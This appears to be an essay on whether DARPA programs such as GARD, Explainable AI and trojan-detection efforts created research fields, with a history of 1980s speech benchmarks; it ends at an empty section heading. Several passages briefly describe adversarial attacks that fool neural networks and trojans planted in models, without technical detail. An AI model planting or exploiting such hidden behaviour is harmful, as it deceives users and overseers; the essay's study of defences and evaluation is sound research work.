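# DARPA programs and the research fields they named: explainable AI, assured autonomy, robustness against deception and trojan detection

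## How a DARPA program works, and what it would mean to create a field

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the arm of the US Department of Defense that funds research that could change what the military can do but may well fail. The government founded it in 1958, as ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversaw a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, spent mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is a smaller agency on the same model that serves the US intelligence agencies. It traces its start to 2007, and it passes its results to those agencies instead of deploying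 technology itself.

Both agencies work through programs, which are research efforts with a fixed term, a stated problem, a budget and a manager. Outside teams carry out the research. In 2016 DARPA had roughly 250 programs running at once, lasting three to five years on average. The public never learns the names of most of them. But the titles of a few AI programs that began after 2015 became names for whole areas of research, or their managers hoped they would. "Explainable AI" (systems that can give users reasons for their outputs) is the best known. Others dealt with assured autonomy (evidence that self-directing machines are safe enough to use), robustness against deception, and finding "trojans" (hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model). All of these affect whether people can rely on AI systems, so it matters for safety whether an agency can create such a field by announcing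 a program, or can only fund and rename work that researchers had already begun.

### From one person's idea to the end of the money

*NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, 2015) is based on interviews with researchers at MIT and officials from several funding agencies. The interviews showed that a DARPA manager typically arrives from outside the agency with a specific technological idea for a program, then often spends a year or more reading, visiting researchers and holding small meetings before asking for proposals. The appointment is temporary, usually three to five years. In the 1960s, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, a manager had to convince only an office director and the head of the agency, and the Congressional Research Service describes the same two approvals in 2021. At the National Science Foundation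 (NSF), a main funder of American university science, panels of specialists by contrast rank the proposals in their own discipline, and managers mostly fund them in ranked order.

DARPA then publishes a broad agency announcement, which defines the problem and invites proposals. For example, it published *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* on February 12, 2019, listing Hava Siegelmann as the manager and setting a deadline two months away. The program addresses a weakness in trained neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Small deliberate changes to an input can make such a network give a wrong answer. DARPA sought a theory of why this happens, defenses that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test those defenses.

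The announcement then divides the problem into "technical areas", and teams bid for one area at a time. Several teams would work on theory and defenses, and a single team would build the testbed. No organization could win work in both areas, so that no team would help evaluate its own defense. DARPA separately recruited a government evaluator to design and run the tests. The program was to last 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, with two review meetings a year.

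DARPA also set the scoring rules in advance. Suppose a network labels 90% of images correctly, an attack cuts that to 10%, and a defense brings it back to 50%. The defense has restored half of the lost accuracy, so it scores 0.5. Teams had to pass 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A second measure divides the accuracy a new defense restores by the accuracy an existing defense restores. For sound and video, the final target on this measure was 100. Even a defense that restored all the lost accuracy could reach that target only if the existing defense restored about 1% or less.

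Piore and colleagues found that DARPA often sets targets like this out of reach on purpose, because missing one starts an argument about whether the goal was right. Managers also tend to redefine a struggling project where another agency might close it. Comparing a program's final results with its opening targets is therefore a poor way to judge either success or failure.

A DARPA program can give a laboratory a large sum, but its total funding is small for a whole discipline. At a 2016 meeting for prospective bidders, Gunning expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or about $6 million to $24 million a year in total (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016). One further team would study the psychology of explanation. In return for funding, the teams accept close supervision. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the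 agency reviewed programs every six months to decide whether to continue funding them and spent a quarter of its budget on testing and evaluation (Government Executive, *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, 2017).

When a program ends, DARPA moves the resources to other priorities, and the manager and support staff typically leave for other jobs. DARPA can start a successor if early results look promising, but no program is permanent. *The DARPA Model* calls these sequences "multigenerational programs". *Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity*, from IARPA's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), states as a principle that IARPA "does not institutionalize programs". A field therefore needs other funding to continue after its program ends.

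### What managers do to build a community

The closest study of how DARPA managers work is Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010), which draws on about fifty interviews to follow four semiconductor technologies that DARPA supported between 1992 and 2008. Fuchs found that in the 1990s managers brought leading scientists together to look for new directions, funded people who were pursuing similar ideas separately, and required them to present their work to one another at workshops. The managers vouched for the new direction to companies and other funders, then took care not to become its permanent source of support.

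For example, one DARPA manager has described how he came to fund research on silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Jason Woo, a UCLA researcher, showed him a graph with two data points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and got a small grant. The manager also telephoned a scientist at IBM, who was studying the same effect and got about $2 million. Another researcher had already shown him that the approach was possible. The topic came from researchers outside DARPA, and the manager noticed that people in different institutions were converging on it, funded them and put them in contact.

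Whether a program can create a field depends more directly on what happens after the first grants. One program manager recalled that DARPA's money gave IBM the validation it needed to spend its own. A professor told Fuchs that NSF grants usually come "in a second wave", after DARPA's support has helped the ideas circulate. If these accounts are right, a few million dollars can attract much larger sums, and people without DARPA contracts may follow. This is also the hardest part of the story to check, since IBM might have invested anyway.

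Interviewees disagreed about whose ideas these were. A former DARPA office director credited everything to a manager with passion and vision, while researchers consistently described the ideas as their own and said the managers funded them and gave them legitimacy. Fuchs reconciles the two accounts by arguing that a manager needs a sense of where ideas might lead but doesn't have to originate them. That seems fair to the managers, but it means a program could claim to have created only contact between people, a shared direction, and credibility with other funders.

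Piore and colleagues make the bolder claim that DARPA creates new research communities, whereas NSF supports existing ones. They compare the program manager to a cocktail party host who chooses the guests, introduces them and changes the subject when conversation flags. Over time the guests develop a common language, which makes them a community. Yet Piore and colleagues also hold that DARPA's projects depend on the scientific base NSF maintains, so on this account a manager can only build a new community from researchers whom others have trained.

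### Who tells the story

Much of this evidence comes from people who ran the programs or received funding from them. DARPA refused to give Piore and colleagues the data they requested to trace projects and participants systematically. They relied instead on MIT faculty, most of whom had received DARPA funding, and they concede that the enthusiasm they met was "perhaps not surprising". They also criticize the largest earlier evaluation, a three-volume study by Reed, Van Atta and Deitchman, which covers most of the famous successes and leaves out projects that DARPA abandoned or never started. A study that selects cases by their outcomes cannot show how often the method works. Even the Congressional Research Service, which has no stake in the agency's reputation, bases its lists of DARPA breakthroughs on DARPA's own booklets.

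Patent figures are of limited help in judging DARPA. In the MIT records for 1997 to 2008, 12.9% of DARPA awards led to a patent, compared with 3.0% of NSF awards, and Piore and colleagues read this as DARPA outperforming the rest. But DARPA's awards were much bigger. It spent about $7.1 million per patent and NSF spent about $6.5 million, so DARPA had no advantage per dollar.

Insiders' accounts are still useful, particularly when they don't flatter the program. Bruce Draper, a later manager of the robustness program, said on the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems* that the first papers on fooling AI systems came out of academia, and that DARPA decided to act once real attacks followed. He had no reason to understate his program's originality. He also hoped that developers would adopt its tools widely, but that can only be checked against the record of who used them.

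### Five questions and what would answer them

A research field consists of people who read and build on one another's work, share some problems and some ways of judging answers, and attract newcomers. Whether a program created a field is too broad a question to answer directly, but it divides into five narrower questions that can be at least partly answered with evidence.

1. Did the program's name come first, or displace earlier names? Dated papers show whether anyone used the term before the announcement. Yearly counts of the new term and its older rivals, in titles and abstracts, show whether it took over. A rising count proves little by itself. If the old term declines while the same people go on publishing the same sort of work, only the label has changed.

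2. Did researchers join without the program's money? Scientific papers usually name their funders, so this is the easiest of the five to check. Work from countries and companies with no contract is good evidence. Two things muddy it. A laboratory that DARPA launched may later live on NSF grants, so its papers still descend from the program; and some researchers adopt a label because they expect funders to like it.

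3. Did people outside the program take up its tests? A benchmark is a shared set of data with a scoring rule, so that different systems can compete on equal terms, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores. DARPA's speech evaluations of the 1980s made this way of organizing research familiar. What counts as evidence is unfunded teams reporting scores on the program's tests. Good intentions do not count. DARPA required a robustness testbed that other organizations could use, and Gunning asked bidders to consider problems that might grow into an open international competition, but neither requirement shows that anyone came.

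4. Did the work outlast the funding? The years after the last phase are the ones to examine: new papers, software that somebody still maintains, conferences, new sponsors. Papers from the final phase can take a year or two to appear, so a short afterglow means little. A successor program complicates the test as well, since the money has then changed its name without stopping.

5. Would the work have grown anyway? Nobody can observe the world in which DARPA stayed out. The next best thing would be to compare teams that narrowly won contracts with teams that narrowly lost, which would take records of the kind DARPA declined to give Piore and colleagues. What remains is indirect: how fast the literature was growing before the announcement, whether a new law or a technical advance arrived at the same time, and how similar topics fared with no program behind them. The robustness program gives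 an early hint of how this can go, because DARPA itself described attacks on machine learning as a "rapidly proliferating" field in the document that launched it.

The answers need to be considered together, because "DARPA created the field" can mean four things, and each would leave different evidence. In the strongest sense, people who would otherwise have worked on other things, or never met, form a lasting community around a problem the program posed. A program can also speed up a field that was already forming. It can give existing work a new name without changing what people study. Or it can merely fund some research, which stops or shrinks when the contracts end.

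| | Name | Researchers without program money | Tests | After the funding ends | Without the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | New with the program | Few at first, then many | Outsiders adopt them | Work continues on other money | Little or no such field |
| Speeding up | May be old or new | Already active, and more arrive | Outsiders often adopt them | Work continues | Much the same field, later |
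| Relabelling | Displaces an older one | Carry on as before under the new name | May have no influence | Work continues, having never depended on the program | The same field under its old name |
| Merely funding | Stays inside the program | Few join | Stay inside the program | Work shrinks or stops | Less research on the topic |

Real programs can fit more than one row. A manager might rename a broad area, speed up one part of it, and fund a lot of work that nobody else picks up. Creating a field and speeding one up are the hardest to tell apart, because the first four columns can look nearly identical and the evidence is weakest in the last column, which distinguishes them. A strong claim that a program created a field therefore requires that, before the program, there were few papers, no settled name, and no sign that the people who later joined were already moving toward the topic.

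## Speech and language evaluations from the 1980s: a testing culture that outlived its program

DARPA's practice of judging AI research by scores on shared tests grew out of its work on speech and language. In the early 1960s, US agencies were funding machine translation and speech recognition, but most of that funding ended after 1966. DARPA resumed funding in the mid-1980s with a program in which a neutral body would score every team's system on the same recordings. Laboratories without DARPA contracts joined in, and by the 2010s much of AI research used similar shared tests. The DARPA tests began about forty years ago, so there is far more evidence about their effects than about those of any program that began after 2015.

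### Pierce's attacks and Wayne's answer

John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, helped end both lines of funding. He was lead author of the 1966 report on machine translation by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the committee concluded the country had enough human translators. It also found that readers took longer to read machine output and understood less of it, even after a person had corrected it. The committee recommended supporting linguistics as a science and building tools to help human translators. Cieri and colleagues quote a historian's judgment that the report "virtually ended" American research on machine translation for more than a decade.

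Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". He thought the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. The letter did not end funding by itself. DARPA went on to fund a program called Speech Understanding Research until the mid-1970s, after which there was a gap of about ten years.

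Pierce had a point about how funders judged results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and archives to trace how AI researchers have measured progress since the 1950s. For three decades DARPA gave a few elite universities millions of dollars with little oversight. A history commissioned by DARPA describes managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they looked for signs of nervousness in the speaker and the audience. Grantees kept a "code of silence" so as not to embarrass one another. One veteran interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language research, recalled the performance metric of those years as "Oh my God it does that?"

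According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA program manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a different approach in 1985, in which researchers would compete for the highest accuracy on data their systems had never seen. Charles Wayne, a new manager from the National Security Agency, took up the idea and organized the first contest in 1987. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) credit Wayne with restarting funding for the whole field and say that no program without this emphasis on evaluation could have won American funding at the time.

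Participants date the restart to 1985, 1986 or 1987, probably because they have different events in mind. The research had resumed before the first contest took place. In February 1986, DARPA held a workshop in Palo Alto to review progress in a speech program that was already running, and the contributors included researchers from MIT and the company Dragon Systems.

That contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies, a research company, used a hidden Markov model. This statistical method learns from recordings which sounds tend to go with which words, then picks the most probable sentence. BBN unexpectedly won by a narrow margin. Five more teams took part the next year, and the statistical method beat the rules decisively.

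### The common task method, step by step

This arrangement is usually called the common task method. Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked at Bell Labs before moving to the University of Pennsylvania, has done the most to explain and promote it. His lecture slides for the university's *Computational Linguistics and Human Language Technology* (2022) describe its parts.

1. The organizers consult researchers, then publish a detailed definition of the task and a plan for evaluating it. In the speech program that DARPA began around 1986, the task was to transcribe sentences that people read aloud on a restricted subject.
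2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, writes software that computes the score automatically. It publishes the software at the start, so every team can run it.
3. All teams receive the same training data, from which their systems learn, and a "development" test set on which they can check their progress.
4. NIST withholds a further test set. A team can adjust a system until it does well on recordings that its members have studied, without making it any better at recognizing speech in general. Fresh recordings expose this.
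5. At set times the teams run their systems on the withheld data and NIST scores the results.
6. The teams then meet, and each must explain its methods to DARPA and to its rivals. They also discuss whether the task, the data or the scoring needs to change before the next round.

This approach directly answered Pierce's criticism. A neutral scorer with a fixed metric leaves little room for what he called glamour and deceit, and because participants must disclose their methods, others learn something from each result. The approach also separated the people who build systems from the people who test them, a rule DARPA wrote into its robustness program three decades later.

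David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, had published much of the reasoning in 1985. He admitted that nobody could yet specify a definitive test of a speech recognizer, but he argued that tests on widely available recordings, with documented procedures, would have "informative, though limited, predictive power". Other people could learn very little from poorly documented tests on private recordings.

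Accounts differ on how the funding worked. Koch and Peterson write that the winner of the competition would get the grant. Cieri and colleagues describe several teams working in parallel, cooperating as well as competing, and adopting whatever had succeeded elsewhere. The second account seems more accurate, since the rule-based approach was tested again the year after it lost.

### Word error rate

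Speech recognition suited this treatment because it has a simple score. A person first writes down what the speaker said, and this transcript serves as the reference. The software lines up the system's output with the reference and counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). Then:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

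If someone says "send the report to the harbor office today" and the system returns "send a report to harbor office to day", it has substituted "a" for the first "the", deleted the second "the", and turned "today" into "to day", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes four errors in eight words, an error rate of 50%. The scoring software aligns the two sentences in the way that gives the fewest errors. Because insertions count, a system that adds many extra words can score above 100%.

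Most people would easily understand that garbled sentence. A system that got everything right except "harbor" would score a much better 12.5% and might send the report to the wrong office. Koch and Peterson say that researchers knew from the beginning that counting words was crude, since it ignores meaning and treats every word as equally important. Twenty years later, some of them wanted to replace it. In *Historical Development and Future Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding*, the report of a working group that met in 2006 and 2007, Baker, Deng and colleagues proposed giving systems the kind of listening comprehension test given to children in the first to third grades, which would reward a system for catching the words that carry the information.

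Even so, the crude score settled a long-running dispute over hidden Markov models, which were much harder to dismiss after 1988. John Makhoul, a lead scientist on BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists who favored theory had called the models "dumb engineering".

### From complaint to constant testing

Some people objected to the tests. In his slides, Liberman recalls skeptics who shared Pierce's view and thought that careful measurement wouldn't help hopeless research. Researchers complained that it was like being in first grade again, with someone telling them exactly what to do and testing them over and over. Koch and Peterson also report the first-grade remark, but they heard it from Liberman, who attributed it to a colleague, so both accounts rest on a single anecdote that can't show how common the feeling was.

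According to Liberman, the published scoring software won over researchers who had objected to two tests a year, and they "began testing themselves every hour". Instead of waiting for NIST, a team could change one part of its system, score the new version on the development data and see at once whether the error rate had fallen. Teams kept the changes that improved their results and discarded the rest, a process Liberman calls hill climbing. Most gains were tiny, and a 1% improvement was cause for celebration, but they added up. In his experience, error rates on such tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, at a point that depends on the task and the quality of the data.

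Disclosure also let teams copy what had worked for their rivals, and let newcomers start from the same data and published methods as everyone else. In an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), Liberman described the method as a precaution against fraud that turned out to speed up scientific communication and lower the barriers to entry. He considered these its most important effects.

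If he is right, unfunded groups should have joined. He reports in his slides that many did, because taking part had become so valuable. Cieri and colleagues also write that such programs attract new research on their problems even without funding. These are statements by participants, and a list of who entered each evaluation and who paid them would be stronger evidence. Some communities also needed little persuading. Church and Hestness point out that researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that DARPA could win over skeptics.

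Evaluation also became standard in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Many of the researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* also place the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The change reached most language researchers ten years or more after the first speech contest. By then they had much cheaper computers and far more digital text, and people trained in statistics and machine learning were arriving in large numbers. The dates alone therefore can't show how much of the change was due to DARPA's tests.

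### How much of this was DARPA's doing?

The people closest to the program make strong claims for it. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman (2016) writes that DARPA "invented" this way of organizing research. A summary of his 2020 history with Wayne, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), credits DARPA with producing the field's core technologies.

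Liberman is not neutral. He founded the University of Pennsylvania's Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies much of the shared data and began with a DARPA grant. Kenneth Church, the other main chronicler, has written a tribute to Wayne and has published with Liberman. Their accounts agree partly because they come from the same small circle. They were in a position to know and may be right, but three favorable histories by two friends and a former program manager are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

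The statistical methods certainly predated DARPA's contest. Baker and colleagues date the use of hidden Markov models in speech recognition to the early 1970s, more than ten years earlier, and cite work by Fred Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM. IBM had its own data and reasons to continue that work. The contest at most raised the method's standing and brought more people to it.

The case that DARPA invented the testing arrangement is also weak. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Jelinek as well as Wayne with a leading part in developing the common framework, which spread with "DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the underlying ideas to work by the engineer Bill Highleyman in the late 1950s. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s, faded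 in the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s.

Machine learning researchers adopted the practice independently at about the same time. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets called the UCI repository online for anyone to download and use to compare methods. This fact is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI owes its benchmarks to DARPA, because it suggests that a looser version of the practice would have spread anyway once files were easy to share.

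Constant self-testing depends on cheap computing as much as on published software. Baker and colleagues begin their list of what improved speech recognition with the steady fall in the cost of computing and memory, which let researchers finish a meaningful experiment in a day or less. They also call shared data and NIST's evaluations "critical" and DARPA's support "essential", but they met at the invitation of a government research office to recommend areas that deserved more funding.

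Unlike IBM and Aha, DARPA had the power to make rivals take the same test and explain their methods. A company can publish its data, but it can't oblige its competitors to reveal how their systems work. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* similarly concludes that DARPA had the authority and money to turn existing ideas into a norm. DARPA's substantial contribution was to speed up a field that already had its research problems, its leading method and many of its people.

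### The name and the money

"Speech recognition" and "machine translation" were in use long before 1985, so DARPA did not name this field. According to Liberman's slides, its managers coined the umbrella term "human language technology" in the 1990s. He and his colleagues use it, and it appears in the titles of workshops and histories. But the term grouped existing subjects without changing what anyone studied, and most researchers still use the older names.

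By the early 1990s, the evaluation method needed more recorded speech and text than any one laboratory could afford. DARPA held an open competition for an organization to distribute such data, and the Linguistic Data Consortium started work in 1992. Its grant required it to become self-supporting through membership and license fees, and it did, so DARPA did not have to fund it permanently. Cieri and colleagues report that thirty years later its catalog held more than 900 collections in 107 languages and dialects.

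It is harder to say whether the research itself outlasted DARPA's support, because DARPA never really stopped supporting language technology. The consortium's catalog includes data from many later DARPA programs, and in 2022 the consortium was still adding data from recent ones. Better evidence comes from subjects that DARPA's language programs did not fund. Koch and Peterson describe how researchers at Bell Labs turned a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks in machine learning. Conferences began to run contests without DARPA or NIST, and companies such as Netflix and Yelp funded their own. NIST is still the neutral scorer in some government programs, including IARPA's leaderboard for trojan detection, but elsewhere it has lost that role. "NIST no longer matters," Church told Koch and Peterson after a period running language research at the Chinese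 company Baidu.

The practice lost some of its safeguards as it spread. Statisticians recommend locking test data away, as NIST did, but *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how machine learning researchers posted their test sets online for everyone to use. It concludes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Recent critics want to restore some of the secrecy. In *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would have been largely familiar to Pallett: supervised tests run under seal, a question bank that the organizers keep renewing, and results that become fully public only later.

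### What a score leaves out

Church, who did as much as anyone to establish the new approach, is one of its critics. In 1993 he helped start a workshop on large collections of text because the main conference had little room for statistical work. The workshop became one of the largest conferences in the field. "Now there is no longer much room for anything else," he wrote in 2011. He and Hestness worry that the literature is turning into a "giant leaderboard", where a paper needs little more than a better number, and an explanation of why a method works may no longer be welcome. They still think evaluation is a great improvement on what came before, when the most senior person's opinion tended to win. Two younger researchers, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), go further. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, they accuse computational linguists of an obsession with such tables,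 which they consider irrelevant to knowledge and harmful to the environment.

Koch and Peterson make the case most fully, arguing that benchmarks helped turn AI into a "monoculture" devoted to one approach, ever-larger neural networks. If a paper counts only when it beats the best existing score, the safest choice for a researcher is to improve the leading method slightly. They estimated publication rates for different machine learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, the year after a network won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly level and so became a shrinking share of a growing field. Researchers had also often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data, but tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots.

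The history of benchmarks, however, makes it difficult to blame them alone for the narrowing of methods. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers competed on shared tests and still pursued half a dozen families of methods, some of them much easier to interpret than neural networks. The narrowing came later, when graphics chips and huge datasets made it possible to improve a score by building a larger network, and when a few companies could afford to do so. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the work, describes benchmarks and neural networks as reinforcing each other, which fits this sequence better. A metric that rewards only accuracy reduces the variety of methods most once one method can be made more accurate by spending more money on it.

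Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, add that tests can hold back an idea until conditions suit it. Neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but for years they could not match statistical systems that had been tuned for a long time. This example is weaker evidence against testing than it seems, because the early networks really were worse, as Lotfi and colleagues' own explanation implies, and later ones scored better on the same tests as soon as they improved. No one knows whether reviewers without any scores would have been more patient.

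Their other argument bears more directly on safety. A speech recognizer's output can be checked against a correct transcript, on which two careful typists would mostly agree. But people have to deliberate over what counts as aligned with human aims, interpretable or safe, and Lotfi and colleagues say nobody has shown that higher benchmark scores mean real progress on these qualities. This seems right for some safety problems and wrong for others. Someone who plants a trojan in a model knows it is there, so a neutral party can score attempts to find it much as NIST scored transcripts. An explanation has no reference transcript to compare it with, and DARPA's Explainable AI program turned to studies of human users.

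## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2016 to 2021: its name, design and results

DARPA's Explainable AI program, or XAI, paid eleven teams to build systems that explain their outputs, and a twelfth to study what makes an explanation effective. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, dates the program from 2017 to 2021. The program's name came to be used across a research field, though DARPA did not coin it and was not the first to pose the problem.

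### An older name

Researchers have tried to make AI systems explain their decisions since the 1970s, when many such systems were "expert systems", programs that applied hand-written rules. Mycin, for example, used a complex set of rules to diagnose illnesses from test results and suggest treatments. Doctors would not accept its diagnoses without an explanation, so the developers had it show how it reached them. This was fairly easy, since a person had written the rule behind every step. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha nevertheless consider these early efforts a disappointment, because users needed more than a summary of the program's inner workings and the systems coped badly with real-world complexity.

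The terms "Explainable AI" and "XAI" appeared in print twelve years before DARPA used them. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) applied them to a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to command an infantry company. The player gave orders to platoons, and the software split each order into smaller tasks. For example, it split an order to clear a building into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then clearing each floor, then each room. Players might not see how one soldier's behavior related to the original order. They could conclude that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes. So the review after each mission let players click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the platoon was doing.

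Van Lent and colleagues said they modeled their work on Mycin and two other explanation systems. Their group at the University of Southern California kept the name "explainable AI", and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes plans to add an automated tutor. In all this work, explanations came from tasks and rules that people had written. DARPA's problem was harder because a trained neural network contains no such tasks or rules from which to draw an explanation.

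Gunning and Aha, who don't mention the Army game, write that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted to make systems easier to understand through effective explanations. The word also reflected an interest in the psychology of explanation. A researcher can call a model interpretable because it is small and simple, without showing it to anybody, but an explanation needs someone to receive it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, who worked on the program's psychology, wrote in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction."

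DARPA therefore applied a label from a small area of military training research, knowingly or not, to a much larger subject that already had other names. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, work on interpretable machine learning dates back to at least the early 1990s, and many of those papers had neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" in the title. Counting papers with those words in their titles would make the subject look newer than it is.

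### Eleven teams and no common test

David Gunning, the program's manager, had master's degrees in cognitive psychology and computer science. He had also managed the DARPA project that led to the voice assistant Siri. At a meeting for prospective bidders on August 11, 2016, Gunning asked for teams that paired a machine learning group with specialists in how people use computers. The explanations were meant for people who depend on a system's decisions. Gunning wanted these users to learn when the system would succeed, when it would fail and when to trust it.

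Work began in May 2017, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. The eleven funded teams included those led by the University of California, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Raytheon BBN. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) led a separate psychology team. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, and David Aha ran the testing there.

DARPA set two problem areas. In data analytics, software searches large amounts of images, video and text and gives recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who must decide which ones to pursue and which are false alarms. In autonomy, the operator of a self-driving vehicle or drone must decide which future missions to give it. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

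Gunning had originally planned something closer to the common task method. Each team would choose its own test problem in the first phase, and in the second every team would face the same problems, defined by the evaluator. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were describing second-phase problems that the teams and the evaluator selected together, and the schedule no longer labeled this phase "comparative evaluations". The first-phase problems included Atari games, pedestrian detection, cooking videos and simulated drone flights, which were too different for anyone to rank one team's explanations against another's. The flexibility let each team study a task that suited its methods, but it left outsiders without a shared test of the kind that had drawn unfunded laboratories into the speech program.

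### Three ways to get an explanation

The teams followed three broad strategies. One, "deep explanation," modifies or adds to a neural network so that it can supply reasons. Raytheon BBN's team used this approach for a system that answers questions about pictures. A neural network consists of many simple units, and the team matched some of them to things a person would recognize, such as wheels. If the units for wheels and handlebars responded to a picture, the system could produce the explanation "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars."

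"Interpretable models" have a structure that a person can follow. Gunning and Aha give the example of Bayesian rule lists, which a 2015 paper used to predict strokes. A computer learns a series of if-then rules from patients' records, and a doctor can go down the list until one fits the patient. The doctor is reading the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

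The third strategy, "model induction", starts with a finished model that may be too complicated to understand. Software varies the inputs, records how the outputs change, and fits a simpler model to the results. The company Charles River Analytics tried a version of this on a network that detects pedestrians. Its software found where the network represented familiar concepts, added or removed them one after another, and built a model of how each affected the network's output. This involved looking inside the network, whereas a strict version of the method would use only its inputs and outputs.

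### A chart without data

DARPA's case for the program rested partly on a chart with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was near the top left, as the most accurate and least explainable method. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were at the bottom right. The three strategies were meant to move these methods toward the empty top right corner. Gunning labeled the chart "notional" in 2016, and Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still showed it with that label near the end of the program.

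Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected that the chart illustrated a myth. It was not based on data, and its axes had no units. It also seemed to show several methods applied once to a fixed dataset, whereas people working on a real problem look at their results, correct the data and try again. A model they can understand helps them do that, so it may become more accurate. Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. In that work, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models were simple.

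Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict arrests equally well.

Rudin also argued that explaining a complicated model after the fact is risky, because the explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation might also predict the model's answers correctly but give the wrong reasons for them. In American arrest data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model built to imitate COMPAS could reproduce many of its predictions by using race, even if COMPAS never did. This is a serious problem for model induction, where the explanation is a second model.

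Rudin was right about the chart, and calling it notional is a weak defense when it served to justify a research program. But Rudin's claim that there is little or no trade-off applies mainly to data with meaningful categories, such as a person's age or an electrical cable's inspection record, and most of the program's test problems involved images, video or games. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in recognizing images, and argues only that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy. Interpretable models were also one of DARPA's three strategies, and Rudin co-wrote the paper on rule lists that Gunning and Aha cite.

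One of the program's results also fits the chart poorly. Berkeley's "guided zoom" method checks whether a network is basing its decision on the same kind of visual evidence it relied on in training, and corrects the decision if necessary. Turek reports that it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are small and don't depend on a person understanding the network, but they came from a technique designed for explanation.

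### How to test an explanation

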